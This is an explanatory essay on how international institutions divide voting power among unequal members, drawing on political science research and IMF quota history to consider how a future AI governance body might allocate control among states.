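# Voting Rules and Unequal Control in International AI Institutions

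## Why large contributors ask for more control

Every state has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, but in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, states that contribute more money have more votes. Any international body for artificial intelligence (AI) would also have to decide how to divide votes among its members, whose stakes in the technology would be very unequal.

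Suppose one state holds most of the world's AI chips, as the United States and its companies roughly do, and about 190 other states want a say in how those chips are used. If each state had one vote, the state with the chips could lose every vote about them, so it would have little reason to join. It would win every vote if votes were proportional to chips, but then the other states' membership would change nothing. The practical problem is to find an arrangement between these extremes that the leading AI powers would join and the other states would accept.

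The leading state holds compute, which means both the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models and the amount of calculation this hardware can do. Control is the ability to determine an institution's decisions. A control asymmetry is a difference between members in that ability.

### The instruments of control

The legal starting point is sovereign equality, the principle that states have equal standing whatever their size or power. Giving each state one vote is the plainest way to apply it. Weighted voting openly departs from it by giving members different numbers of votes, usually based on contribution or size. Founders can reduce this inequality with basic votes, an equal number given to every member before weighting. If two members have 90 and 10 weighted votes, adding 10 basic votes to each brings them to 100 and 20, which lowers the ratio from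 9:1 to 5:1.

Thresholds matter as much as voting weights. A supermajority is a required share of votes above one half, such as two thirds or 85 per cent. A veto is the power of one member to stop a decision. The rules may grant a veto explicitly, or it may result from the threshold. If a decision needs 85 per cent of the votes, any member with more than 15 per cent can block it alone. Under a double majority, a decision must pass two counts, such as one by state and one by contribution. Under consensus, no votes are counted, and a decision stands if no member formally objects.

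A permanent seat is a place on a governing body that a named state holds without election. It may or may not carry a veto. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, the UN's main body for peace and security, each have a veto.

A member's share of votes can be a poor guide to its influence. If a body has two members with 51 and 49 votes and decides by simple majority, the smaller member can never change the outcome. Analysts therefore calculate a voting power index, which measures how often a member's vote decides the outcome. These indices don't measure informal control, which is the influence members have outside the voting rules through staff, money, information or agenda-setting.

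### The Rational Design conjecture

In 2001 the political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal proposed in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* that states design institutions to serve their own goals. Differences in design, including whether members have equal control, would then follow from differences in the problems states face. They compared institutions on five features: membership (who may join), scope (which issues the rules cover), centralisation (whether a single body carries out the main tasks), control (how members make collective decisions) and flexibility (how the rules adjust to new circumstances). For control they concentrated on voting, which outsiders can observe, but noted that the rules for choosing officials and raising money also matter.

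They then linked these features to the underlying problems in a series of short propositions, which they called conjectures because they had adapted them from existing game-theoretic models without deriving them formally. Three of the conjectures, V1 to V3, concern control.

Under V1, each member has less control as membership grows. In a large body, each state gives up its veto because it benefits when no other state can block decisions, and it can still withdraw if things go badly. The European Union, for example, moved towards qualified majority voting as it grew. Under V3, members keep more power to block decisions when they are uncertain how the world will turn out, because states dislike risk and a veto protects them from outcomes they could not foresee.

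V2 applies most directly to compute. It reads, "Asymmetry of control increases with asymmetry among contributors (number)." Here "number" is a variable that covers both how many actors an issue involves and how unequal their capabilities are.

The reasoning behind V2 starts from the intuition that a member's control over an institution tracks its importance to the institution. Koremenos and colleagues compare this to the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that sets each player's payoff according to what that player adds to the coalitions it might join. States that pay more dues, or whose behavior is critical to the institution's success, will demand more control, and the other members will grant it to keep them in. The founders of the UN gave the permanent members of the Security Council their special position because they considered those states' military and financial support essential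 to enforcing resolutions. Koremenos and colleagues also cite weighted votes in the IMF.

A state can claim more control because it pays more in dues or because the institution depends on its behaviour. For AI, the second reason may be more important. A compute-rich state could pay modest dues and still be vital. An agreement to limit the training of the largest models, for example, would have little effect if the state where most of that training takes place stayed out.

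V2 alone does not determine how an AI institution would divide control. V1 suggests that each member would have little control in an institution with 190 members, while V3 suggests that members would have vetoes, since governments cannot know what AI systems will be able to do in five years. Koremenos and colleagues accepted that their conjectures might not all apply to a given case, and they mostly left aside how the conjectures interact. The case studies published alongside their article also gave V2 little support.

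The desire for control can also shape contributions. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) describe an example in *Rational Design* from the Bretton Woods negotiations, where governments designed the IMF. The United States executive used its bargaining power to cap the largest contribution at what Congress would authorise. It did so with votes in mind, since votes followed contributions and the cap prevented any other state from gaining greater control.

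### Outside options and the price of joining

Koremenos and colleagues studied the institutional designs that states settle on but did not examine the bargaining behind them. They assumed that states gain over the long run from the institutions they take part in, and abandon those from which they do not. That assumption is enough to work out how much control a state can ask for. A state joins an institution only if membership is worth more than its outside option, which is what it can get by staying out or leaving.

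In a simple example with three states, A holds most of the compute, and B and C hold little. An agreement among all three is worth 100 units a year, from fewer accidents and wider access to models, while an agreement that leaves any of them out adds nothing. Without an agreement, A gets 50 units a year because it can build and sell AI systems without much help, and B and C get 10 each. The example crudely assumes that each member's share of the 100 units equals its share of control, and that B and C always have equal shares.

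| A's share of control | A would get | B and C would each get | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 33.3 | 33.3 | A stays out and keeps 50 |
| 60 per cent | 60 | 20 | All three join |
| 85 per cent | 85 | 7.5 | B and C stay out and keep 10 each |

Any share for A between 50 and 80 per cent leaves all three better off than they would be outside. The Shapley value gives one share in that range. It is the average of what a state adds when it joins, taken over the six possible orders in which the three could join. A adds 80 when it joins last (100 less the 20 that B and C have without it) and 50 otherwise. It joins last in two of the six orders, so its average is (2 × 80 + 4 × 50) ÷ 6 = 60. The same calculation for B or C gives (2 × 40 + 4 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20.

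If A's outside option falls from 50 to 20 while its chips stay the same, A has much less leverage. This might happen because its companies depend on foreign customers, or because an accident in B would hurt A as badly as one at home. Equal control, worth 33.3 to each state, is now good enough for A, and its Shapley value falls to 40. The state that can ask for the most control is the one that loses least by staying out. That will often be the state that contributes the most, but not always. For AI, it is not obvious how far a state's compute protects it from what happens elsewhere.

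The assumption that benefits follow vote shares can fail because a member's control can exceed its share of the votes. With 60 per cent of the votes and a simple majority rule, A would decide everything. To give A a large share of control and leave some for the others, the founders would have to raise the threshold. At two thirds, A could block any decision but would need either B or C to pass one.

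States do bargain in this way, with mixed success. Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* describes a dispute between the United States and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. The United States paid the largest share of the budget but frequently lost votes because each state had one vote. In 1984 it threatened to withdraw and, as V2 would predict, asked for decision rules that would require the support of major contributors. UNESCO refused, and the United States left and stayed away for nearly twenty years.

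Lipscy argues that such threats work better when an institution faces competition. Many kinds of donor can distribute development aid, so a state unhappy with the World Bank, which lends for development, can pursue the same ends elsewhere. A single institution with near-universal membership is better suited to managing international financial crises, so a state unhappy with the IMF has few alternatives. Japan campaigned for more influence in both institutions from the early 1980s and achieved its aims much faster at the World Bank.

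On that reasoning, AI bodies founded today would face considerable competition. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen prominent AI governance bodies and instruments out of more than a hundred. Several Western-led bodies admit only states that share certain values, while WAICO, which China proposed in July 2025, was to be open to any sovereign state. A government that dislikes one body's terms can therefore consider another, though the value of that alternative depends on what the other body can deliver. When Guey and colleagues wrote in June 2026, it was still undefined who would pay for WAICO and who would make its decisions.

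*Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) models a superpower bargaining with other states that hold vetoes. The superpower's outside option, which is to act alone or with an ally, helps it reach agreements that the other states would otherwise veto, because they prefer a compromise to being bypassed. The compromise still usually falls short of the superpower's ideal. If the other states are unsure whether the superpower would really act without them, bargaining can fail and lead to unilateral action that every party wanted to avoid.

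### How too much control shrinks the institution

When A asks for 85 per cent in the three-state case, B and C refuse, and A falls back to 50 per cent although it could have had nearly 80. With many members, the loss is more gradual and easier for the leading state to overlook.

Suppose that each of the 190 states in the earlier example adds 1 unit of value if it joins, perhaps by opening its data centres to inspectors. The leading state's degree of control determines how much of each unit it keeps, and the joining state gets the rest. Staying out is worth 0.15 to 100 of the states and 0.45 to the other 90, which have better alternatives. If the leading state keeps half of each unit, all 190 join and it collects 95. If it keeps four fifths, only the 100 states with poor alternatives join and it collects 80, so having more control over a smaller institution leaves it worse off.

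This depends on the mix of members. If 130 states had the poor alternative, keeping four fifths would bring in 104, and a self-interested leader would choose the narrower body. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, modeled a related trade-off, in which the largest state chooses how much to demand of the others, knowing that some will not join if it demands too much. A very large leading state forms a narrow coalition of members who contribute heavily, while a smaller one forms a broader coalition whose members each commit to less. The model is about demands for contributions, so it applies to voting rules only by analogy. Still, it suggests that the more one state dominates compute, the less it may mind a small AI body, which is inconvenient for anyone who wants a universal one.

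Whether a small club of states is enough depends on the task. A few states can share the cost of research among themselves, but they would find it harder to enforce a ban on a dangerous use of AI if developers could move to a state outside the club. Koremenos and colleagues argue more generally that excluded states might evade or undermine the rules.

Members can also lose faith in an institution after they have joined. Stone argued in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that states with attractive outside options cannot commit to rules that hurt them on issues they care about intensely. Organisations have therefore developed informal procedures to accommodate powerful members. If those members use their privileges too freely, they damage the legitimacy that made the organisation useful to them. Stone's example is the IMF, which had tilted so far towards American preferences that it lost much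 of its legitimacy in the developing world. The Security Council failed in the opposite way. When it did not support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq, the United States bypassed it.

### Prediction and fairness

V2 is a prediction about what some states will demand and what others will grant. It could be true even if states made every concession out of fear of being left with nothing, and it does not imply that a compute-rich state deserves more votes. The claim that those who contribute more ought to decide more needs a separate moral argument that addresses the principle of sovereign equality. Governments tend to conflate the two. In its dispute with UNESCO, the United States threatened to leave and also complained that decisions were going against the countries that supplied most of the budget.

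Beliefs about fairness affect the bargaining because they affect what a state will sign. In 1926 the League of Nations, the predecessor of the UN, proposed to give Germany a permanent seat on its Council. Brazil wanted one too, and objected that the Americas had no permanent representative. Lipscy recounts that Brazil could have had a compromise, a "semi-permanent" seat that it would keep for as long as the League's Assembly kept electing it. Brazil found this unacceptable, left the League and never returned. In the three-state case, B and C would each gain materially from any terms worth more than 10 to them. But if they regard anything less than 20 as an insult and would rather stay out, the most that A can ask for drops from 80 per cent of the control to 60 per cent.

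## Do existing organisations fit the prediction?

Governments often argue over how many votes states should get for their contributions. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes a recurring pattern: rich states demand more power because they pay more, and poor states invoke sovereign equality in reply. A few famous disputes can't show which side usually prevails, so researchers have collected the founding rules of hundreds of organisations and treaties and checked whether unequal founders chose unequal rules.

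### Voting rules in 266 organisations

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, recorded the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded by states from 1944 to 2005. They included only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and regular plenary meetings. For each organisation, they recorded the rule that the most senior body used for ordinary substantive decisions. Every member normally sits on this body.

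About 45 per cent of the organisations used majority voting (including supermajority rules), in which every state has an equal vote and no state can block a decision alone. About 35 per cent required unanimity, which gives every state an equal vote and a veto. Only about 20 per cent used weighted voting, so roughly four in five gave their members formally equal votes.

That count is weak evidence about V2 (the conjecture that control becomes more unequal as contributors become more unequal) because it includes organisations whose founders were fairly equal. Blake and Payton therefore estimated how features of an organisation changed the probability of each voting rule. The figures below are for an organisation of average size and date that has none of the other features in the table.

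| Feature | Rule it makes more likely | Increase in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or fund | Weighted voting | 76 |
| Commodity organisation | Weighted voting | 30 |
| Major power among the founders | Weighted voting | 8 |
| International security body | Unanimity | 48 |
| Other economic body | Unanimity | 36 |

Of these features, having a major power among the founders is the closest to what V2 describes, but it has the smallest effect. An organisation with none of the features had a 2 to 7 per cent chance of weighted voting, depending on its size. With a major power among the founders, the chance was still about 15 per cent or less.

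The organisation's task mattered far more. A development bank cannot lend unless some states put in large sums, and a commodity organisation cannot manage a market without the main producers and consumers. Blake and Payton argue that these states know the organisation needs them and make extra votes a condition of joining. That fits the reasoning behind V2. General military or economic power seems to be a poor substitute for being needed in this way.

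Organisations with more founding members were less likely to require unanimity, as V1 predicts. For organisations without the features in the table, the estimated chance of unanimity was about 50 per cent with five founding members and about 25 per cent with fifteen. Above forty members, it was close to zero, and the chance of majority voting was over 90 per cent. The founding members' level of democracy made no significant difference.

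This is a rough test of V2. The model records only whether any major power took part, so a body with one major power and thirty small states counts the same as a body of five major powers. The coding normally follows the plenary body, so it can also miss privileges on smaller councils, such as permanent seats. Finally, Blake and Payton could not find a voting rule for a fifth of the eligible organisations, and these were less likely to have had a major power among their founders.

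Practice may also differ from the written rule. Payton (2010) observed that almost all organisations have official voting rules but often decide by consensus. Gould (2016) pointed out that the 266-organisation data set does not code consensus explicitly, although organisations increasingly use it. Blake and Payton reply that members bargain knowing how a vote would go. The Inter-American Development Bank, for example, takes most decisions by consensus but has dropped loan proposals that would have failed in a formal vote.

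Since the late 1970s, fewer new organisations have chosen weighted voting, though the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which dates from 2016, weights votes by contribution. Britain joined with about 3 per cent of the votes and the Netherlands with about 1 per cent, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review. Forethought tentatively suggests that Western allies would accept weighted voting among themselves, and that most of the opposition to it comes from developing countries.

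### A random sample of treaties

Most treaties create no new organisation, so a study of organisations leaves out much of international cooperation. Barbara Koremenos, one of the three political scientists who proposed the conjectures, tested V2 on a wider range of agreements in *The Continent of International Law*. The opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, describes the book's random sample from the UN Treaty Series, the UN's published collection of registered treaties. The sample covers economics, the environment, human rights and security, and includes both bilateral and multilateral agreements.

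Koremenos treats power asymmetry as a property of the whole group of states that make an agreement, alongside their number and how much they differ in other respects. The test also covers forms of control other than votes. States that are powerful in the subject at hand might give themselves weighted votes, but they might also impose one-sided monitoring that applies to only some parties.

Koremenos (2016), in *Asymmetric design rules, voting, and power*, concluded that agreement design "neither completely reflects nor completely ignores the realities of power". This gives V2 moderate support, and the random sample makes the result more informative than it may look. Anyone who picks cases by hand will tend to choose the IMF or the Security Council, where unequal control is obvious, whereas a random draw mostly brings up agreements that few people have heard of. However, many of those agreements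 have no governing body and therefore no votes to weight, so the finding can't be turned into odds for an organisation that does vote.

Koremenos also raises the possibility, which Stone has argued for, that powerful states exert control informally, while the written law reflects what all the parties could agree on. A rich state without extra votes might, for instance, earmark its contributions for projects it favours. If this is common, control can be very unequal even under a treaty with equal terms, and studies of written rules will understate powerful states' control.

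### Vetoes and exit rights for weaker members

When a weak state joins an organisation, stronger members may later change policies at its expense. *Insuring the Weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, 2024) argues that weak states protect themselves by obtaining either a veto or an exit clause (a legal right to withdraw) in the founding treaty.

An earlier draft of the study, *Insuring the weak: Exit clauses in international organization*, sets out the reasoning as a game between a powerful core and a group of weak members. Suppose cooperation is worth 30 units to the core and 10 to the weak, and the weak would lose 4 units through damaged reputation and legal trouble if they left without a legal right to do so. Once the organisation exists, the core can adopt policies that shift value from the weak to itself, and it will shift as much as it can without driving them out.

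| Safeguard in the treaty | The core can take | The core ends with | The weak end with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 44 | −4 |
| Exit clause | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Veto | 0 | 30 | 10 |

Without a safeguard, the weak would accept losing 14 units, because leaving would also put them at −4, which is worse than never having joined. They foresee this and refuse to join, so the core never gets its 44. An exit clause lets the weak leave without a penalty, so the core can take at most 10. In practice it would probably have to take slightly less, or the weak would gain nothing from joining. A veto protects everything the weak have. The core would therefore prefer an exit clause and the weak would prefer a veto, and the outcome depends on who can make the final offer.

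The result changes if a state that leaves can profit from the restraint of those that stay. Under an agreement to limit AI training, for example, a state that left could train larger models while the others kept to the limit. If the weak gain 6 units by leaving and still lose 4, the core can now take only 8 units before they leave. That would leave the weak with 2 units, and they would join on those terms without any safeguard. In the model, the core then offers neither a veto nor an exit clause.

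Daßler and colleagues first tested the theory's claims about exit clauses. Their draft used 264 organisations, mostly from Blake and Payton's data but with some founded as late as 2014. It measured each founder's material power with an index of total and urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. It measured inequality as the spread of the founders' scores relative to their average. The draft estimated that a treaty had about a 40 per cent chance of containing an exit clause if the organisation decided by unanimity, and almost 70 per cent if it did not. For organisations without unanimity, the estimate rose above 90 per cent when the founders were most unequal.

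The published study covers treaties from 1945 to 2005 and also tests vetoes. In a summary for the political science blog The Loop, Daßler and colleagues report that organisations whose founders were more unequal in power tended to have more vetoes and exit clauses, and that the two safeguards acted as substitutes. Exit clauses appeared in 41 per cent of organisations with unanimity, 57 per cent of those with majority voting and 77 per cent of those with weighted votes.

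These findings complicate V2. A veto that every member holds is an equal rule, so if unequal founders are more likely to adopt one, unequal power leads to equal formal control, the opposite of what V2 predicts. An exit clause is easier to reconcile with V2. Strong members get more votes, and weak members can leave if the strong abuse them. The 77 per cent figure suggests that this bargain is common. Daßler and colleagues quote an adviser to the US State Department who described the right to withdraw from the IMF as a brake on the members with the most votes.

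A powerful state may want a universal veto for itself, so accepting one may be less of a concession than it appears. Australia was the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association, an organisation of states that produce aluminium ore, and it stood to lose majority votes. It wanted unanimity, and the other founders agreed in order to secure its membership. Blake and Payton classify unanimity as an equal rule, but here the founders adopted it to satisfy one important member.

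A veto is also worth more to some states than to others. In the earlier three-state example, A had by far the best outside option, so it could block a proposal and wait for a better one much more easily than B or C could. Unanimity would give all three states the same formal rights but leave A with the most bargaining power.

The safeguards study also calls for caution. The draft says that its hypothesis about exit clauses is not causal, since founders choose the voting rule and the exit rule together. Powerful states also have their own reasons to want a legal way out, so an exit clause does not prove that weak states asked for it. In their summary, Daßler and colleagues warn that declining powers now use vetoes and exit clauses to extract concessions. The power index also fits AI poorly because it counts steel and soldiers but not technology. A small country that made all the world's advanced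 chips would still score as weak.

### Institutions that never formed

All of these studies examine agreements that states concluded. When negotiations collapse because the parties cannot agree on control, there is no treaty to code, so the failure does not appear in the data.

The distortion can be large. Suppose that states try to found 100 organisations in which one member would contribute far more than the rest. The large contributor insists on weighted votes in 60 of the negotiations and accepts equal votes in the other 40. The other states refuse weighted votes in 40 of the 60, and those negotiations fail. Another 10 fail for unrelated reasons, all of them among the 40 where the contributor accepted equal votes. That leaves 20 organisations with weighted votes and 30 with equal votes. A researcher who looked only at these would report that 40 per cent use weighted voting, but large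 contributors demanded it in 60 per cent of the negotiations and got it in only a third of those.

The bias can also run the other way. If large contributors walk out whenever the others insist on equal votes, organisations with weighted votes will be overrepresented among those that survive. In both cases the data include only terms that both sides could accept, so they can't be used to estimate how often such terms exist, which is what someone planning an AI institution would most like to know.

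Koremenos devotes an appendix of *The Continent of International Law* to selection. It includes a statistical model in which whether a case enters the data and what researchers then observe are linked outcomes. It also discusses the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would prohibit nuclear test explosions. Governments finished negotiating the treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

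Sometimes an organisation with equal votes forms without an important state, yet it would still appear as a success for equal votes in a data set of founding rules. Developed countries protested against majority voting during the negotiations on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The convention created the International Seabed Authority to oversee mining on the deep seabed, and the United States is not a member. Forethought tentatively attributes the US absence to the refusal of weighted voting, though a decision to stay out of a large treaty rarely has a single cause.

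States that dislike the terms of formal organisations can also cooperate informally. *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger, 2016) describes the growth of bodies such as the Group of Twenty, which typically lack a large bureaucracy and a firm basis in international law. Blake and Payton's data do not include informal bodies without a permanent secretariat.

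Informal bodies may not stay informal. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) used legal documents and interviews with a dozen negotiators and staff members to trace how several networks of officials developed, including ones for police cooperation. Many of the networks later admitted countries that had dissented, and also set up or enlarged independent secretariats. Leading AI powers might likewise begin with an informal club and admit other states once its main rules were in place, so that the newcomers would be bargaining over an institution that already worked without them.

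### What the evidence implies for an AI body

The likely voting rule depends on the body's task. If most of the world's states founded a general forum on AI, Blake and Payton's estimates would point strongly to majority voting, even with a major power among the founders. A leading AI power might accept majority voting if the forum could only make recommendations, but would be much less likely to do so if the forum could restrict the use of that country's chips.

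A body that pooled money or compute and decided who could use it would resemble a bank or fund. For a fund of average size, the estimated chance of weighted voting is about 80 per cent. A body that restricted dangerous AI training would be more like a security organisation, for which the estimated chance of unanimity with fifteen founders is about 73 per cent. These figures are extrapolated from organisations founded by 2005, half of which had fewer than ten founding members, and apply only if the states reach an agreement.

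Compute also resembles a commodity in that a few states control most of the supply, which makes weighted voting more likely. But commodity organisations could base votes on exports and imports, which are easy to define and which governments already record. An AI body may lack a comparable measure.

Unless the body required unanimity, its treaty would very probably include an exit clause, given how unequal the founders would be. Although the clause would protect weaker members from some abuses, it would benefit the leading power more, because an agreement to limit training could survive a small state's departure but probably not the leader's.

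The hardest case is a body that needs both near-universal membership and the cooperation of a few indispensable states. In Blake and Payton's data, organisations with large memberships tended to use equal votes, while those with indispensable contributors tended to use weighted votes. The founders of the IMF and the World Bank faced both conditions and chose weighted votes with a right to withdraw.

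## Turning contributions into votes: the International Monetary Fund

The IMF has weighted its members' votes since the 1940s, so its history shows how contributions become votes and what happens to the weights as economies change. Each member must contribute a set amount of money, called its quota, which determines most of its votes and affects how much it can borrow. A country that often needs loans but has little to contribute therefore has few votes on their terms.

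### From economic data to a calculated share

The IMF has a formula for estimating what share of total quotas each member should have. Members agreed on the current version in 2008. It starts from a country's percentage share of four world totals, which Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025), in *A Challenging Imperative*, set out as follows:

Calculated share = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

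The IMF then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

GDP, the value of a country's output, is a three-year average weighted 60 per cent to GDP at market exchange rates and 40 per cent to GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP), which corrects for price differences between countries. PPP makes poor countries' economies look larger because services are cheaper there. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments to and receipts from the rest of the world. Variability measures how much a country's receipts and capital flows fluctuate around their trend, which roughly indicates how likely the country is to need a loan. Reserves are a country's official holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets.

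China, for example, has 18.3 per cent of world GDP at market rates and 19.1 per cent at PPP, for a blended share of 18.6 per cent. Half of that, 9.3 points, goes into its score. China also holds 26.4 per cent of the world's reserves, but reserves carry so little weight that they add only 1.3 points. Its smaller shares of openness and variability supply the rest, and its final calculated share is 14.6 per cent.

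The choice of variables matters most for small, rich trading economies. Openness accounts for 70 per cent of Luxembourg's calculated share and GDP for only 5 per cent. Openness counts gross flows, so a component counts twice if a country imports it and then re-exports it inside a finished product. IMF studies in 2013 and 2014 found no evidence that variability tracks a country's need for loans, and it is so closely correlated with openness that it adds little. Outside experts and IMF staff have suggested dropping one or the other, but each variable benefits some members.

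### What compression changes

The exponent of 0.95 is called the compression factor because it narrows the gaps between members. If one country's score is 10 times another's, compression reduces the ratio to 8.9. It reduces a ratio of 1,000 to about 708.

According to Colodenco and colleagues, compression lowers the calculated shares of the eight largest members and raises those of all the others. The break-even share is therefore close to the eighth-largest, which is between 2 and 3 per cent. The effect on any member can then be roughly estimated, because if the break-even share is b, a raw share s becomes s^0.95 × b^0.05. With b at 2.5 per cent, the United States, whose calculated share is 14.8 per cent, must have started from about 16.2 per cent, so compression lowers its share by about 1.4 percentage points. A very small country with a raw share of 0.001 per cent would end up with about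 0.0015 per cent, a gain of nearly half but only about 0.0005 percentage points.

### From quotas to votes

A member's quota-based votes depend on the actual quota it negotiates, which can differ greatly from its calculated quota. According to the IMF, a member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of its quota. The SDR is the IMF's unit of account and was worth about $1.30 in December 2024. Basic votes make up 5.502 per cent of all votes.

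IMF members had a total of 5,041,052 votes on 30 April 2025 (IMF, 2025). About 277,000 of these were basic votes, or 1,452 for each of the 191 members. The quotas in the table are calculated from the remaining votes.

| | United States | China | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota (millions of SDRs) | 82,994.2 | 30,482.9 | 2.5 |
| Votes from quota | 829,942 | 304,829 | 25 |
| Basic votes | 1,452 | 1,452 | 1,452 |
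| Total votes | 831,394 | 306,281 | 1,477 |
| Share of quotas | 17.42% | 6.40% | 0.0005% |
| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.08% | 0.03% |

If votes came only from quotas, the United States would have about 33,000 votes for each one of Tuvalu's. Basic votes lower that ratio to 563 to one. They multiply Tuvalu's share of the vote by more than 50 but reduce the US share by less than one percentage point. They matter far more to the very smallest members than compression does, and compression affects votes only when members follow the formula.

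Basic votes made up 11.3 per cent of the total when the IMF began, and their share rose to about 16 per cent in the late 1950s as new members joined. But the founders had given each member a fixed number of basic votes, so their share fell as quotas grew, to about 2 per cent by 2008. The 2008 reform raised basic votes and fixed them as a percentage of the total, so that later quota increases can't reduce their share. Anyone who writes basic votes into a new treaty would do well to set them as a percentage too.

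A larger share of basic votes could also end the American veto. If members restored basic votes to 11.3 per cent of the total, the United States would still have about 15.5 per cent of the votes. If basic votes made up 15 per cent, it would have 14.9 per cent and could no longer block decisions that need 85 per cent. Such a change would require amending the IMF's founding treaty. The United States could block the amendment because, according to the IMF, it needs the approval of three fifths of the members with 85 per cent of the votes.

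### Why actual quotas differ from calculated ones

The formula has never settled quotas by itself. In 1944, negotiators chose its variables and weights to produce quota shares that the major economies had already agreed on. The IMF's governors now review quotas at least every five years, but any change needs 85 per cent of the votes. Without the United States, the other 190 members together have 83.51 per cent, so they can't change the distribution even if they all agree. A member's quota also can't change without that member's consent.

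In practice, shares change when total quotas grow and some members' quotas grow faster than others'. The IMF has used three methods to divide an increase: raising every quota by the same percentage, which leaves shares unchanged; distributing the increase according to the formula; and giving special increases to selected members. On average, about 70 per cent of past increases went to members in proportion to their existing quotas, so fast-growing economies fell further behind their calculated shares.

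| | Actual share of quotas | Calculated share | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.43% | 14.78% | −2.65 |
| Euro area and United Kingdom | 26.48% | 22.07% | −4.40 |
| Japan | 6.47% | 4.34% | −2.13 |
| China | 6.40% | 14.61% | +8.21 |
| Other emerging and developing economies | 32.04% | 31.79% | −0.25 |

Emerging and developing economies produce about 60 per cent of world output at PPP but have about 40 per cent of the IMF's votes. By the IMF's own formula, their quota share is about 8 percentage points too low, and China accounts for the entire shortfall. Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the poorest quarter of members would all lose share if the IMF applied the formula in full. China has the clearest grievance, because it still has slightly fewer votes than Japan, whose economy is about a fifth the size at PPP. Colodenco and colleagues calculated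 these figures from the IMF's 2024 data.

Applying the formula in full would also give the United States 13.99 per cent of the votes and end its veto. Without compression, the formula would leave it with about 15.3 per cent on the rough estimate above, just over the 15 per cent threshold for a veto. Governments know that adjusting an exponent can therefore decide who has a veto.

Colodenco and colleagues looked for a better formula that members might accept. They assumed that neither the United States nor the euro area with Britain would give up its blocking share, and that neither would let China acquire one. China's voting power more than doubled in all 17 alternatives they tried. When they removed variability, or both variability and openness, and made no other correction, China gained a veto. Their preferred versions put 85 per cent of the weight on GDP and strengthen compression to about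 0.90, partly to keep China's share below 15 per cent. This resembles the method of 1944, when the parameters were chosen to produce an acceptable result.

### The 2010 reform and its delay in Congress

The last real change in quota shares came from a package that the IMF's governors approved in December 2010. It doubled total quotas, from SDR 238.5 billion to about SDR 477 billion, and moved shares towards China and other emerging economies. The US Congress also had to approve the package, and took five years to do so.

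The United States stood to lose very little from the reform. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014), a briefing for legislators, noted that the American vote share would fall slightly and that the veto would survive. The total American commitment would not increase, because the money would come from a supplementary IMF fund to which the United States had already pledged. A year later, with the package still awaiting approval, the Congressional Research Service (2015) reported that opponents doubted that emerging economies supported the norms of the international financial institutions. Congress approved the package in December 2015, and it took effect the next month.

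The American government had negotiated the reform and wanted it, so this was not simply a leading power defending its votes. A state's veto can in practice belong to its legislature, which did not negotiate the deal and may have other disputes with the government. If a state held a veto in an AI body, the other members would have to allow for the same risk.

### The 16th Review and the position in late 2026

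The next review ended in 2020 without any increase. *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019) had warned that the first Trump administration did not favour a change in quotas. In December 2023, at the end of the 16th General Review, the governors agreed to raise every quota by 50 per cent, which would leave each member's share unchanged.

They could have distributed the whole increase according to the formula without ending the American veto. China's quota share would have risen from 6.4 to about 9.1 per cent. The American share would have fallen to 16.5 per cent, or 15.7 per cent of the votes once basic votes are included. A second increase on the same terms would have left the United States with 15.1 per cent of the votes, and a third would have ended its veto. These figures assume that calculated shares stay constant, but they suggest that the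 veto alone did not rule out a substantial gain for China. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, describe a broader reluctance in the United States and Japan to give China a much larger role.

Even the proportional increase has been delayed. Governments had planned to approve it domestically by mid-November 2024. The IMF has since extended the deadline several times, most recently to 15 November 2026 (Yaregal, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, 2026). In April 2026 the IMF's managing director was optimistic that the US Congress would approve the increase that year (Reuters, *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower*, 2026). In mid-October the US Treasury was still seeking approval.

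Governments have postponed the question of shares to the 17th Review, which is due to finish in 2028. They had given the IMF's Executive Board, which runs its daily business, until June 2025 to propose ways to realign quotas, possibly with a new formula. In April 2025 they settled for general principles as a first step. The IMF (2026) published these a year later as the Diriyah Guiding Principles. Under them, quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, and the poorest members should keep theirs. Reform should be gradual and widely acceptable, without "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. The principles contain no numbers, and there is no new formula yet.

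Reform remains politically difficult. In September 2026 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the BRICS group, which includes China, India and Brazil, again called for a stronger voice for emerging economies, as Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026) reported. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) summarises a statement made on 14 October by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He accepted that any realignment should reflect members' relative positions in the world economy and use a new formula, but he also said that the IMF has enough resources and that future reviews should depend on whether it needs more. If it does not, there will be no increase to divide, and shares will stay the same.

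### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

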